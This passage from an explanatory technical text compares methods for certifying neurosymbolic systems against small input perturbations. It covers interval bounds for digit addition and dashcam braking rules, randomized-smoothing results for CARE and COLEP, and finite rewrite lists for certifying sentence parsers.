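Manginas and colleagues tested how much the looser limits cost. Their digit network was 98% accurate, and the budget was 0.001 per pixel. They compared intervals throughout with a hybrid that used intervals for the network and an optimization solver for exact limits through the circuit. The table shows the share of sums that each method certified:

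| Digits added | Intervals throughout | Exact limits for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The loose limits in the circuit account for less than two percentage points of the fall from 91% to 77%. Most of the fall comes from having more digits that could fail. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of being safe, the shares would be 90.6% for two digits and 78.2% for five, close to what the hybrid achieved.

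The difference in speed was much larger. The interval method ran on a single processor thread, while the solver could use up to 1,024. With a budget of 0.01, the solver still failed to finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, needed an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network without any rules.

The other experiment used dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The circuit calculates

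P(rules satisfied) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. An image counts as robust if the probability stays above 0.5 under every allowed perturbation. Each image took about 0.09 seconds, with these results:

| Budget per pixel | Images certified |
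|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These budgets are smaller than the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can record. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that change is about 0.004, four times the largest budget in the table. The certificates therefore cover little more than the original picture.

Attacks may still fail at 0.001, despite the 0% in the last row. The intervals widen as they pass through the networks' six layers, and Manginas and colleagues attribute most of the accumulated error to the networks, not to the small circuit. They expect much larger certified budgets from networks trained to be easy to verify. A less strict proof can also increase the budgets. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, 2025) reports certified budgets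 up to 3.31 times larger on standard tests of ordinary networks, with at least 99% confidence instead of certainty. Even that increase would leave every budget in the driving table below one brightness step.

The certified property is also weaker than safe driving. If the detector misses a red light and the car accelerates, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the car obeyed the rules. A car that always brakes also satisfies the rules.

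### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can shift the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so an answer with a large enough lead must remain the most common.

The guaranteed Euclidean distance is

safe distance = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

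Here σ is the strength of the noise, a and b are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the safe distance is about 1.28. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a whole pipeline as easily as to a single network. But the shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

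*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this method to certify a system with weighted rules. The system recognises 50 kinds of animal using a main network, 85 networks for attributes such as "furry", and further classifiers for groups such as big cats. Its 1,590 rules include "if it is a raccoon, it is furry". Exact reasoning with so many rules would take too long, so another neural network approximates it.

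The table compares CARE with the best competitor that uses no rules. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a system is guaranteed to classify correctly under the stated change.

| Task | Guaranteed change | Best without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Distance of 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Five-letter words | Distance of 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Traffic signs | Distance of 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
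| Malicious PDF files | Any 7 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

For the animal pictures, a distance of 2.0 is enough to change four of the 150,528 numbers from 0 to 1, or all of them by about 0.005. This allows much larger changes than in the driving experiment, but the guarantee takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which required a total of 860,000 runs per picture for the main network and the attribute networks alone.

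CARE's lead on animals comes mostly from its higher accuracy on unperturbed pictures. At the same noise level, it classified 87.0% of these correctly, compared with 54.0% for the competitor that did best at distance 2.0. At that distance, CARE kept 71% of its accuracy and the competitor kept 67%. Part of the lead may come from the extra labels and the approximating network, which also learned from the correct answers.

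In the PDF results, most of the gain seems to come from the extra labels. Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise from 22.6% to 54.5%, but a network that learned the same labels without any rules reached 53.8%. The rules seem to help most with the words, where there are only 50 possibilities and any three letters identify the word.

Smoothing can also supply the intervals for a proof that propagates them through the rules. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) smooths each perception network separately. If a smoothed network gives "animal" a probability of 0.9, that probability stays between 0.78 and 0.96 under any perturbation no larger than half of σ. The paper then bounds how much the final answer can change when all the networks' probabilities vary within their intervals.

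Using rules about primate families, Yang and colleagues certified more than 50% of images at a distance of 0.5 when the attack reached half of the networks. This condition favours the defence, because all the networks receive the same picture and an attacker who changes it normally affects them all.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to systems that output a set of possible labels. Without attacks, a standard statistical method can ensure that the set contains the correct label in, say, 90% of cases. COLEP calculates how far an attack within the budget could lower that share. Its weighted rules first correct the probabilities, much as KEMLP's do. Kang and colleagues prove that the rules give a stronger guarantee than a single network if the additional detectors are informative enough.

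### Certificates for sentences

A pixel budget is useful because people agree that a tiny change to every pixel value doesn't change what a picture shows. Sentences have no agreed distance of this kind. Counting changed words doesn't work, because a single word can reverse an instruction. Distances between the vectors a language model uses for words are also unreliable, because "red" and "green" occur in similar sentences and often have similar vectors.

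Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting how much an attack could change the networks' confidence, rather than how much it could change the text. Their system extracts prices and price changes from stock news, and its rules require the two to agree. They certified almost 100% of the results even when an attack could shift every network's confidence by up to 0.5. This guarantee covers the reasoning stage, but it doesn't establish which rewordings would shift the confidence by less than 0.5.

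A finite list of rewrites does allow a complete proof. For "slice the red tomato carefully", a designer might permit three wordings of the verb ("slice", "cut up", "cut into slices"), two of the object ("the red tomato", "the tomato that is red") and three of the manner ("carefully", "with care", "taking care"), which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 sentences. If the parser always gives the same output for the same sentence, running it on all 18 shows whether it is robust to these rewrites, however it works internally.

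Longer sentences soon have too many combinations to check. Ten places with five options each give almost 10 million sentences. Sharing codes between words, as Jones and colleagues did for typos, reduces the number of inputs that the parser can receive. In principle, a verifier could also draw a box around the vectors of all permitted synonyms and carry it through the parser, but the resulting limits would be looser.

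Someone still has to decide which rewrites keep the meaning, and the proof covers only the rewrites on the list. To also catch missed-change errors, the designer can write a second list of sentences that must change the output, such as "slice the green tomato carefully" and "don't slice the red tomato".
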